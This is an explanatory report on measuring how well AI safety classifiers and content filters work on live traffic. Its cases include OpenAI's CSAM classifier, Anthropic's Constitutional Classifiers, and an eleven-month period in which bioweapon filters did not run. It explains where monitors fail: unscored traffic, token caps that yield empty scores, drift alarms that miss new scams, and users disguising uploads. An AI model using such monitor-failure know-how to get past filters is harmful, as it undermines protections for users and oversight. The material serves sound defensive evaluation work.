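Anthropic tried another approach with Clio, a tool for analysing large numbers of conversations with its Claude models (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, and software then groups similar summaries. To check Anthropic's safety classifiers, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each conversation in a random sample a "concern score" from 1 to 5. They then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

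The correlation between the groups' concern scores and how often the classifiers flagged them was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two rose together in a perfect straight line. Groups with high concern scores but few flags pointed to possible misses. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. Groups with low concern scores but many flags pointed to false positives, including advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

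Neither the correlation nor the 31% is an estimate of recall. If the classifiers caught half of the violations in every group, the correlation could be perfect while recall was 50%. Some of the role-play conversations may also have been harmless. Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern scores as the truth, so the comparison could not reveal violations that Claude and the classifiers both missed. They also acknowledge that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding rare behaviours, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

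Clio is most useful for deciding where to look for misses. An operator could treat a suspicious group as a separate stratum and label a random sample from it to estimate how many misses the group contains.

### When the labeller makes mistakes

All these estimates depend on reference labels, and a labeller's precision falls at low prevalence just as a filter's does. Let π be the true prevalence, s the labeller's recall and e its false-positive rate. The share of items that the labeller calls violations is

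q = sπ + e(1 − π)

Suppose prevalence is 0.1%, and the labeller finds 90% of violations and mislabels 1% of harmless items as violations. Then q, the share of items labelled as violations, is 0.09% + 0.999%, or about 1.09%, eleven times the true prevalence. If this labeller checked the 5,000 unflagged items from the first example, it would report about 50 false violations and one real one. The operator would conclude that the filter had missed about 10,000 violations and that its recall was 9%, when the best estimate with correct labels is 83%.

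Human reviewers can make this kind of error too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people sorted items one at a time while one category became rarer. Without feedback on their answers, they began to put items in that category they would previously have left out. A reviewer who has read 3,000 harmless messages might start to count rude ones as harassment.

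Language models now do much of this labelling because they are fast and cheap. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest has cut its cost per label by about 95% and can measure prevalence daily instead of monthly or quarterly. On two policies, a majority vote of three model labels had an F1 1.8 and 0.6 points lower than a single human reviewer's, while a majority vote of three human reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher. A single human label therefore isn't a very reliable standard either. Pinterest writes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives, because these distort the estimate most when violations are rare.

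The remedy that takes the least work is for people to recheck every item that the model calls a violation, about 51 items in the sample of 5,000. This removes most of the false violations but doesn't catch violations that the model labelled harmless.

### Correcting the estimate

If the operator knows the labeller's error rates, a formula can correct the estimate without rechecking. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening. It solves the equation above for π:

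π = (q − e) / (s − e)

In the example, this is (0.0109 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.1%, the true prevalence. But the estimate depends heavily on e. An operator who believes e is 0.9% would get about 0.21%, about twice the true value, and one who believes it is 1.1% would get a negative number. To measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 38,000 harmless items.

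Researchers often have far fewer labeled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper make similar points. The false-positive rate it uses, 3.2%, is based on three errors in 94 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. When the measured share is below 3.2%, the paper sets the corrected estimate to zero. For a content filter, such a zero would not mean that there were no violations.

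Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine many model labels with a few human ones. People label a random sample of the items that the model has labelled, and the estimate is

π = H + λ(A − B)

H is the share of the sample that people label as violations, B is the share of the same sample that the model labels as violations, and A is the share of all traffic that the model labels as violations. The original method sets λ to 1, so it corrects the model's overall figure by the average difference between human and model labels in the sample. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

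When violations are rare, the original version can give a larger margin of error than ignoring the model. Suppose the model labels a million items and people check 10,000 of them, finding 10 violations. The human labels alone give a prevalence of 0.10%, with a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points. With the model from the example and λ at 1, the margin grows to about 0.20 points, because the number of false positives varies by chance from sample to sample. PPI++ would set λ to about 0.08, nearly ignoring the model, and the margin would be only about 4% smaller than with human labels alone. If the model wrongly labelled only 1 in 10,000 harmless items, λ would be about 0.9 and the margin would be less than half of what human labels alone give.

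The Rogan-Gladen correction has a similar limit. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for when using human labels to calibrate a model produces a more precise estimate than using the labels directly. By this formula, a model that is right 99% of the time on both violations and harmless items improves precision only if prevalence is above about 1%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the model would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

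Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid when only prevalence changes, because the labeller's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, becomes biased if the human labels come from a period with a different prevalence. But a labeller's error rates, like a filter's, are averages over many kinds of content, so they may change when the mix of content changes.

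*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly old error rates can mislead. It measures a labeller's quality as s − e, which is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for a useless one. When one language model judged two other models' answers to biology questions, the judge's quality was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Applying the same error rates to both models could produce a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. An operator who applies January's error rates to July's traffic takes the same risk. It is safer to have people check a new random sample of the traffic being measured.

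A correction for the labeller's errors can also fail when the labeller and the filter tend to miss the same violations. Suppose the filter flags 1,000 violations and misses 200, and the labeller finds 95% of the flagged violations but only 20% of the missed ones. The labeller then finds 40 of the 200. Correcting for a labeller recall of 95% raises this to 42, so the filter's recall appears to be 96% when it is 83%.

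Such low recall does occur. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a model checking the work of AI agents in production caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. In one case the model flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the true rate from a flagged rate of zero. Even when model labellers do better, their recall varies with the kind of content. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) tested them on election-related posts and found that recall ranged from 0.68 for satire to 0.90 for speculation.

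Adding more models may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of automatic judge and found that they tended to make errors on the same items. The operator needs to know the labeller's recall on the violations the filter missed, and the only unbiased way to measure it is to have people find some of those violations in a random sample.

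## What have published tests on live traffic measured?

Companies have published few results from live traffic, and most of those are flag rates or comparisons between two filters, which are much easier to obtain than recall. The best-documented recent cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, while social media platforms publish statistics on their whole moderation systems.

### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

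OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, dated 16 November 2026, announced a classifier that scores how likely an image is to show child sexual abuse. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main US reporting system for this material, helped train and evaluate it. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that the partnership gave OpenAI access to restricted data from past cases. Past cases are useful for measuring recall but a poor guide to precision on a live service, where nearly all images are harmless.

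OpenAI compared its new classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with its existing tool on images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, and that an image it flagged was about twice as likely to contain abuse.

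The third result follows from the other two. Suppose the old tool flags F images, of which V are abusive, so its precision is V/F. The new classifier flags 0.52F images and also finds V abusive ones. Its precision is

V / 0.52F = 1.92 × V/F

or about 1.9 times the old figure. "Roughly the same number" leaves a little room on either side. If the new classifier found 5% fewer abusive images than the old tool, the ratio would be 1.83, and if it found 5% more, 2.02.

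The ratio doesn't determine either tool's precision. If both tools found the same number of abusive images, the old tool's precision was at most 52%, because at any higher precision the new classifier would have found more abusive images than it flagged. Any lower figure is possible, and the meaning of the improvement depends heavily on which is right. The table shows three possibilities for every 100 images the old tool flagged.

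| Old precision | New precision | False positives, old tool | False positives, new classifier | Fall in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 98 | 50 | 49% |
| 20% | 38% | 80 | 32 | 60% |
| 40% | 77% | 60 | 12 | 80% |

All three rows are consistent with 48% fewer flags. In the first, reviewers still see 25 harmless images for every abusive one, while in the last, more than three-quarters of the flagged images are abusive.

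The 48% reduction would also change with prevalence, even if both tools kept the same recall and false-positive rate. If the share of abusive images in the middle row halved, both tools would find half as many, their false positives would stay about the same, and the new classifier would flag 53% fewer images than the old one. If the share quadrupled, it would flag only 30% fewer, because the abusive images that both tools find would make up more of each total. A service with a higher share of abusive images than ChatGPT would therefore save proportionally less review work by switching. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), a news summary, describes the test as an initial evaluation and cautions that results may differ on other services.

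If an old tool and a new one find the same number of abusive images in the same traffic, they have about the same recall, but that recall could be 95% or 40%. They may also find different images, so a service that switched to the new tool could start to miss a kind of abuse it used to catch.

ChatGPT's traffic may have changed since the test, because OpenAI announced other measures the same day. Newsroom America reports that ChatGPT now interrupts people who try to find abusive material and explains the consequences. OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, or longer for repeated violations. If these measures work, people will upload fewer abusive images, and the classifier's precision will fall along with prevalence. A later evaluation could then make the classifier look worse only because attempted abuse had dropped. Recall may also fall if some people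 start disguising their uploads.

OpenAI discusses the gap between test sets and real traffic in the classifier's model card, which describes the model's intended use, performance and limitations. In *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), ROOST, a non-profit that builds free safety software, praises the card for explaining why precision on a held-out test set can be very different on a live service. ROOST adds that the classifier performs less well on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. ROOST is not a disinterested reviewer, since it worked with OpenAI to build the classifier into its own moderation tool, Coop. A service that hosts mainly video has no published figure to start from, and one whose uploads include many images of very young children should expect lower recall than the overall figure.

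### Why the partners' figures differ

Three companies tested the classifier before its release. Newsroom America gives one figure from each:

| Partner | Result | Closest standard measure |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video generators for developers | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | Precision at a high threshold |
| invideo AI, which makes a video generator | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | None, though it depends partly on precision |
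| SafetyKit, which sells moderation software | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall on one kind of content |

fal and invideo AI counted different outcomes, so their results don't show that the classifier worked almost three times as well at fal. fal counted only high-confidence flags, which should have higher precision than flags at a lower threshold. Its reviewers also had to confirm that the material was new, so an abusive image that was already known might not have counted. invideo AI counted bans, which may understate the number of correct flags because several flags may concern the same account and others may lead only to a warning.

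A difference in prevalence could produce a gap this large even if the two companies had measured the same thing at the same threshold. A precision of 72% means 2.57 correct flags for each false one, while a precision of 25% means 0.33. If recall and the false-positive rate were the same on both services, the one with 72% precision would need about eight times the prevalence of the other. Services with different products and customers could easily differ by that much.

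SafetyKit's 90% is recall, the share of known cases that the classifier found. It does not measure how many harmless drawings the classifier would flag, so a service with many cartoon fans might get high recall and still have a very long review queue.

The uncertainty in each figure depends on the number of cases behind it. If fal's reviewers had confirmed 18 of 25 flags, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 52% to 86%. If they had confirmed 720 of 1,000, it would run from 69% to 75%. Both intervals account only for chance in which flags were chosen, not for a different mix of uploads the following month.

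### A recall figure from prompts designed to cause violations

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes another way of measuring recall for the filters on its image generator. The company ran prompts it had written to produce forbidden images. An automatic grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus as the reference label. It then counted how many violating images its filters would have caught, either from the prompt or from the image. OpenAI warns that these results don't represent how often such prompts arise in production traffic.

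The test shows how a change to the model can alter a filter's recall. OpenAI first ran 3,112 prompts in the generator's standard mode, but this produced too few violations to measure recall well. It then ran the same prompts in "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before generating an image.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
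| Violating images caught by either filter | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violating images missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Recall was almost nine percentage points lower in thinking mode, although users would have received violating images about equally often. OpenAI explains that it trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones, which left fewer violations for the filters to catch. The remaining violations were probably harder to recognise. An operator who looked only at recall might wrongly conclude that the filters had become less effective at protecting users.

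The 464 violations in thinking mode also came from repeated runs of the same prompts, so they provide less evidence than 464 independent cases. Live traffic would have a different mix of prompts in both modes, so neither recall figure would necessarily hold.

### Anthropic's refusal rates

Anthropic's published live-traffic figures for Constitutional Classifiers, its filters for dangerous scientific information, give the share of traffic that the filters would refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports an increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals, based on a comparison of guarded and unguarded versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The sample included traffic from both free and paying users.

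An increase of 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations is a small count, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Treated as a simple proportion, the increase has a 95% Wilson interval of 0.24% to 0.59%. Whether it is statistically significant depends on how the two versions are compared. If the unguarded model refused 100 conversations and the guarded one 119, a test that treats these as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.19, which is not significant. But both versions received the same conversations, and McNemar's test takes this pairing into account. If the filter added 19 refusals and removed none, that test gives a p-value far below 0.001, which would clearly show that the filter had an effect.

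The researchers treat added refusals as false positives, which is reasonable when almost all users are harmless, but a few of the 19 refusals could have been responses to real requests for help with weapons. Without labels for the refused conversations, the result is an approximate upper limit on the added false-positive rate and does not measure precision.

The same paper reports that an early prototype, tuned to stop as many attacks as possible, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Better training data and thresholds reduced this to about 1.74%. The 0.38% came from filters built with the same improved method, but their policy covered only chemical weapons, while the prototype's also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The refusal rate was more than four times higher under the broader policy, so a published rate is of limited use unless readers know which policy was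 tested.

An average over all traffic can also hide which users are most affected by refusals. The researchers found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so the overall refusal rate would rise if those questions made up more of the traffic.

The 2026 successor provides a larger set of comparisons. Cunningham and colleagues give production refusal rates for four versions of the system:

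| System | How it works | Production refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Checks prompts and replies separately | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Reads each reply together with its prompt | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Sends suspicious exchanges to a second classifier | 0.036% |
| Production grade | Uses the chat model's internal activity for the first check, then a second classifier | 0.050% |

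The researchers set the thresholds of the first two systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, a nearly twofold difference. For the two-stage cascade, the researchers set the second classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone, and the complete system refused 0.036% of production traffic. An operator who expected 0.1% in production would have overestimated refusals for all three systems, by 37% to 178%.

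Some of the differences may come from the traffic. The paper's tests used Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the last-generation system, Claude Opus 4 for the next two, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the production-grade system. People may use these models for different things, and the models write different replies. A fair comparison would run all four filters on the same exchanges.

The headline drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is a reduction of 87%, but the reduction from the last-generation system in the table, which refused 0.073%, is only 32%. The two older figures come from different policies and thresholds, so much of the apparent improvement since 2025 may have come from where the researchers set the threshold. The production-grade system also refused more traffic than the two versions before it. Its main advantage over them in routine use is that it needs far less computing power.

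The 0.050% flag rate comes from the shadow deployment in December 2025. Chance has little effect on the rate if there is enough traffic. Even a million independent queries with 500 flags would give an interval of about 0.046% to 0.055%. However, a 32-day average can hide large daily changes. With equal traffic each day, the filter could have flagged 0.04% of queries on 31 days and 0.36% on the other, and still averaged 0.05%. The period also included the Christmas holidays, when students and office workers probably used Claude less than usual.

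The 0.05% may not carry over to the next Claude model either. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers Claude Sonnet 4.5 computes while it writes a reply. A new model computes different numbers, so the developers would have to train a new probe and measure its flag rate again. In an earlier experiment, a probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. Scientists could therefore have a worse experience with the new system even if the overall refusal rate stayed the same.

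Neither paper used production traffic to estimate recall. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data more representative of production traffic could improve future classifiers. Such data would probably also make offline flag rates predict live flag rates better.

### Agreement with a stronger classifier

In an October 2026 self-assessment, Anthropic compared one classifier's verdicts with those of a stronger one. The first classifier flagged 78% of what the stronger one flagged, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% is recall only if the stronger classifier is always right.

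Suppose the stronger classifier flags 1,000 items, of which 800 are violations, and misses another 400 violations. The weaker classifier flags 780 of those 1,000 items, an agreement of 78%, but its recall could be anywhere from 48% to 98%. Recall is 48% if the 220 items it leaves out are all violations and it also misses the other 400, because it then catches 580 of 1,200 violations. Recall is 98% if the 780 items are all violations and it also catches the other 400, for a total of 1,180. Its recall is more likely to be below 78% than above it if the two classifiers tend to miss the same things, as classifiers trained on similar data often do.

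If the 1% false-positive rate is the share of items flagged by the weaker classifier among those the stronger one passed, some of these "false positives" may be violations that only the weaker classifier caught. A rate of 1% would also be far too high for automatic blocking on most services, and it is twenty times the entire flag rate of the production-grade system. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a filter with a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision of about 7%. A classifier with these error rates would be much more suitable as a first stage that selects items for closer examination.

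Agreement is still useful, because a company can measure it on a large sample without asking people to read private conversations. It can show that a cheaper classifier is a good substitute for a more expensive one on current traffic, at least for the harms that the expensive one detects. If agreement then falls from 78% to 60% on samples large enough to rule out chance, and neither classifier has changed, the traffic must have changed. Steady agreement is weaker evidence that the traffic has stayed the same, since both classifiers could be missing the same new kind of violation.

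### Platforms' prevalence figures

Social media platforms rarely publish the recall of a particular filter, but some, such as Meta, publish prevalence, the share of views that were of violating content. Prevalence figures are among the few public statistics that include missed violations, because reviewers sample what users saw instead of what the platform removed.

Prevalence can rise because a filter got worse or because more abuse arrived. Suppose 1,000 violating posts arrive each day and the filter catches 90%, so users can see the other 100. If the filter later catches only 80%, but just 500 violating posts arrive each day, users can still see 100. An outsider would see no change in prevalence, even though the filter now misses 20% of violations instead of 10%. Prevalence also depends on how widely the platform's recommendation system distributes each post and how quickly moderators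 remove it after a user complains.

The number of removals alone also doesn't show how much a filter misses. Suppose 1,000,000 violations arrive in the first half of a year and 1,250,000 in the second, and a filter catches 900,000 in each period. Its recall falls from 90% to 72%, and missed violations rise from 100,000 to 350,000. If false positives stay the same, the number of removals and the precision don't change.

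An outsider could calculate recall from the number of correct removals and the number of missed violations, and would then see the fall in this example. But platforms count removals in posts and prevalence in views, and the removals include posts that users reported or human moderators found. For outsiders to calculate a filter's recall, a platform would have to publish correct removals and missed violations in the same unit, for the same period and policy, and count the filter's removals separately.

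Figures from NCMEC and other child-safety hotlines have a similar problem. ROOST points out that they reflect how much abuse companies detect and report, not how much occurs. A small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports. If thousands of smaller services started using better classifiers, reports could rise even if abuse stayed the same or fell.

### Error rates under the EU Digital Services Act

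Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services, apart from most small firms, to publish a content moderation report at least once a year. Services that use automated moderation must describe its purposes and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report every six months and to break these indicators down by each official EU language.

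The breakdown by language is useful because a filter can fail in one language while its overall figures look normal. But the Act doesn't define accuracy, and the literal measure, the share of all decisions that are correct, is almost uninformative when violations are rare. In their paper on the Act, Wei, Zufall and Jia argue that the term should mean precision and recall. They also note that the Act leaves open which items a platform should test and whose judgment counts as correct. The European Commission has since introduced common reporting templates, which make reports easier to compare. However, two platforms' error rates still aren't comparable if one audits a random sample and the other counts successful appeals.

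Appeals are a particularly weak basis for estimating a filter's error rate. Suppose a filter removes 10,000 posts in six months and 2,000 of them are harmless, so 20% of its removals are wrong. If 5% of the people who posted the harmless ones appeal and all of them win, the platform reverses 100 decisions, and the error rate appears to be 1%. In the next six months, the filter wrongly removes 3,000 of 10,000 posts, but only 3% of the people affected appeal. If they all win, the platform reverses 90 decisions, and the apparent error rate falls to 0.9% even though the true rate has risen to 30%.

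A short failure would barely change even a well-measured half-yearly figure. If recall is 90% for 25 weeks and 45% for one week, the average is about 88%, assuming the same number of violations arrive each week. An outsider would have little reason to suspect the one bad week. The reports are more useful for noticing large, lasting differences, such as much lower precision in one language than in the others over several reporting periods. To attribute such a difference to the filter, the outsider would also need to know that the policy, the threshold and the measurement method had not changed.

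### Why companies disclose little, and the case for model cards

If a classifier's developer publishes nothing, buyers have even less to go on than the readers of these reports. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes a market with fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously unseen abuse images. Some developers train a classifier on confirmed abuse material. Others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, which can miss images where the child's face isn't visible or where there is no explicit nudity. Buyers often can't find out which method a product uses. François and colleagues say that, as a result, safety teams set thresholds wrongly, assign too many or too few reviewers, or give up on the tools.

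Rodriguez and colleagues think weak competition is one reason developers of child-safety classifiers don't publish cards. Developers of general AI models do so partly because customers can choose among hundreds of alternatives and want to compare their performance. Customers for child-safety classifiers have few options and face high switching costs, so they have little power to demand the same. A company that publishes a weak result, as OpenAI did with a 61% detection rate for one group of children, also invites criticism that its silent competitors avoid. The researchers add that companies fear legal liability, but argue that hiding a weakness does not protect the children whom the classifier fails to help.

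Another worry is that people will use published weaknesses to evade the filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* leaves out certain details of its method for security reasons. François and colleagues reply that attackers find weaknesses on their own, and that companies should use several layers of protection instead of relying on secrecy. Their reply is less convincing for very specific information, such as an exact threshold or a disguise that currently works. But to interpret a live test, readers most need the dates, the number of items reviewed, the labelling method and the overall precision, which would be of little use to someone trying to get an image past a filter.

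The lack of shared tests is a more practical obstacle. Possessing abuse images is illegal in most countries, so independent researchers can't simply assemble a test set. François and colleagues suggest that NCMEC or a similar organisation could keep the images on a secure server, run developers' classifiers there and return the results. This would allow fair comparisons on the same images. The results wouldn't predict a classifier's precision on a particular service, because that depends on the service's harmless uploads. The organisation would also need to add new material regularly to keep the recall figures current.

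A model card also goes out of date if its developer never updates it. OpenAI's card can help a service choose a threshold in November 2026, but it can't show whether precision has fallen by the following summer. To track that, OpenAI would have to repeat the online evaluation at the same threshold and add each result to the card, with the date and the number of images that people reviewed. Services that use the classifier could publish the same figures for their own traffic, so that new customers could check the results from services like theirs.

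## Can a change be detected without new labels?

Labelling traffic is slow and expensive, so operators also monitor statistics calculated from unlabelled traffic. These can show within hours that the traffic has changed. They can't show whether the filter has become less accurate unless the operator assumes something about the change, and checking that assumption requires labels. Operators can detect one serious failure without labels, because they can check whether the filter is running at all.

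### Is the filter running on all the traffic?

A filter that is switched off has a recall of zero, however well it did in its last test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed an eleven-month failure of this kind, which Constantin (2026) details in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

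The cause was a flag meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the models' safety. These numbers are fairly reassuring, though a review by one model can't find what that model doesn't recognise. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the document, Anthropic's main worry is that it may have made similar mistakes elsewhere.

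Monitoring the classifier's scores would not have revealed this gap, because unscored traffic doesn't affect the flag rate or any other statistic computed from the scores. To find it, the operator has to compare the number of items the classifier scored with the number the service handled. The second number must come from a separate system, such as the one that bills customers or serves replies, because the filter's own log may omit the same traffic.

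The operator should also make this comparison for each route into the service. The contractors' exchanges averaged about 400,000 a day. If the filter stopped covering that route, coverage on the route would fall to zero. But on a service that handles 100 million exchanges a day, overall coverage would fall only to 99.6%, which could be mistaken for ordinary technical errors. Another simple check is to send a planted violation through every route each day and confirm that the filter both blocked and logged it.

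Even a filter that runs on every item may not produce a valid score for each one. Leong tested reasoning models, which reason in hidden text before they answer, as safety classifiers. Operators can save money by capping the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that a model may generate. With a cap of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each used all 16 on hidden reasoning and returned an empty reply to all 100 prompts. With a cap of 500, they gave valid scores to 99 or 100 of the prompts and separated harmful from harmless ones perfectly.

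Leong's software recorded each empty reply as 1.0, the most dangerous score, so 12 of 31 models in an initial screening seemed to rate everything as harmful. The opposite default would have passed everything, and neither default would have produced an error message.

A less severe cap could be harder to notice. For half of its replies to be valid, o3 needed a cap of 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts and 117 on harmful ones. At 80 tokens, it scored only about 13% of the harmful prompts, while Leong's fitted curve implies that it would score over 99% of the harmless ones. If 1 in 1,000 items were a violation, less than half a percent of all items would lack a score, but they would include most of the violations. The harmful prompts also differed in length and ended in machine-generated strings, so something other than harmfulness may have made o3 use more tokens. The software should record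 an empty reply as a failure, and the operator should investigate if many items suddenly get identical scores.

### What an operator can watch

Once the operator knows that the filter is running, the simplest figure to monitor is the flag rate. The earlier filter that catches 90% of violations flags about 1,900 items per million. At a million items a day, if items were independent, the daily count would be within about 85 of 1,900 on 95% of days. Real counts vary more because of weekends and busy accounts, so it is better to set the normal range from the filter's own history and compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks.

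The flag rate only counts items above the threshold. The operator can also use the rest of the scores by comparing today's score distribution with the distribution from a reference period. The table shows invented figures for a filter that flags items scoring above 0.8.

| Score | Share last month | Share today | Running total last month | Running total today | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 6.0 points |
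| 0.2 to 0.4 | 6.0% | 9.0% | 96.0% | 93.0% | 3.0 points |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 98.5% | 97.0% | 1.5 points |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 0.3 points |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two running totals. Here it is 0.06, although the individual scores might show a slightly larger gap inside one of the bands. For two independent samples of n items each, chance produces a KS statistic above about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time. This limit is 0.19 for samples of 100, 0.06 for samples of 1,000 and 0.002 for samples of a million. A busy service will therefore find statistically significant changes that are too small to matter, so it should also set a minimum size for changes worth investigating.

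The population stability index, or PSI, adds up the changes in all the bands:

PSI = Σ (today's share − old share) × ln(today's share / old share)

In the example, the PSI is about 0.034. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little has changed, and one above 0.25 means a lot has. But the flag rate has risen from 0.2% to 0.5%, so reviewers have two and a half times as many items to check. The top band contributes only 0.003 to the PSI because it contains so little of the traffic, and the KS statistic has the same weakness. The flag rate is therefore worth monitoring even when either statistic is low.

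Small changes that persist are easier to detect with a running total called a cumulative sum (CUSUM). Suppose a filter normally flags 1,900 items per million, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 100. Each day, the operator calculates how many standard deviations the count is above normal, subtracts an allowance of 0.5 and adds the result to the total. If the total falls below zero, it is reset to zero. An alarm goes off when the total exceeds 4.

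| Day | Flags per million | Standard deviations above normal | After the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,990 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2,020 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1,960 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2,040 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2,010 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 1,980 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 2,060 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

None of the seven days looks unusual by itself, since a daily limit of two standard deviations would be 2,100 flags. The running total detects the rise, which averages about 6%, after a week. A second total can track falls in the same way, which is useful because the flag rate may drop when people learn to avoid the filter. If daily counts were independent and followed a bell curve, each total would give a false alarm about once a year. An operator who tracked thirteen categories would have 26 totals and get a false alarm about every two weeks.

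Some changes in content have little effect on the scores but affect the embeddings. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two samples of embeddings using a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for very different ones. The operator adds the average similarity within the old sample to the average within the new one, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. If the averages are 0.50, 0.54 and 0.45, the result is 0.50 + 0.54 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.14. When both samples come from the same traffic, the result should be close to zero. To find out how large it can get by chance, the operator can pool the two samples, then repeatedly split the pool at random and redo the calculation.

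The operator can also monitor how often a second classifier disagrees with the filter. If disagreement rises, people can review the specific items on which the two differ, which the other statistics don't identify.

### What sets off an alarm, and what does not

A drift alarm is an automatic warning that a monitored statistic has changed more than chance would explain. It responds to how much of the traffic has changed, which may have little to do with how much harmful content the filter misses.

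Suppose the filter that normally flags 1,900 items per million gives a score of 0.05 to each of 1,000 scam messages of a new kind. Alarms based on the filter's scores for all traffic probably won't go off, even though recall halves. The flag rate stays the same, and the KS statistic can change by at most 0.001, the share of traffic that is new. That is below the 5% significance threshold of 0.002, even with two samples of a million items each.

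Suppose a horror series becomes popular, and 100,000 harmless chats about its plot score 0.3 instead of the usual 0.05. The filter correctly passes all of them, but the KS statistic rises to about 0.10, a hundred times the largest change the scams could cause, and sets off an alarm.

Disagreement would reveal the scams if the second classifier recognised them. Two classifiers that usually disagree on 300 items per million would then disagree on 1,300. If both missed the scams, the number would stay at 300.

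Monitoring smaller parts of the traffic also helps. Suppose the scams all come from new accounts, which normally send 9,000 messages a day. The scams are then 10% of that group's messages instead of 0.1% of all messages, so a change in the group's scores or embeddings is much easier to see. But an operator who watches fifty groups instead of one will get more false alarms.

### How well the alarms worked in Leong's tests

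Leong tested these statistics on two small safety classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Leong exposed all four models to five types of shift, with 20 random variations of each and two window sizes, for 800 runs in total.

Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The monitor stored the first 100 or 200 scores as a reference and used the KS statistic to compare them with the latest 100 or 200. To set the alarm limit, Leong ran 50 streams without a shift, recorded the highest KS statistic in each and took the 97th percentile. Each run also had a control stream that contained only harmless prompts.

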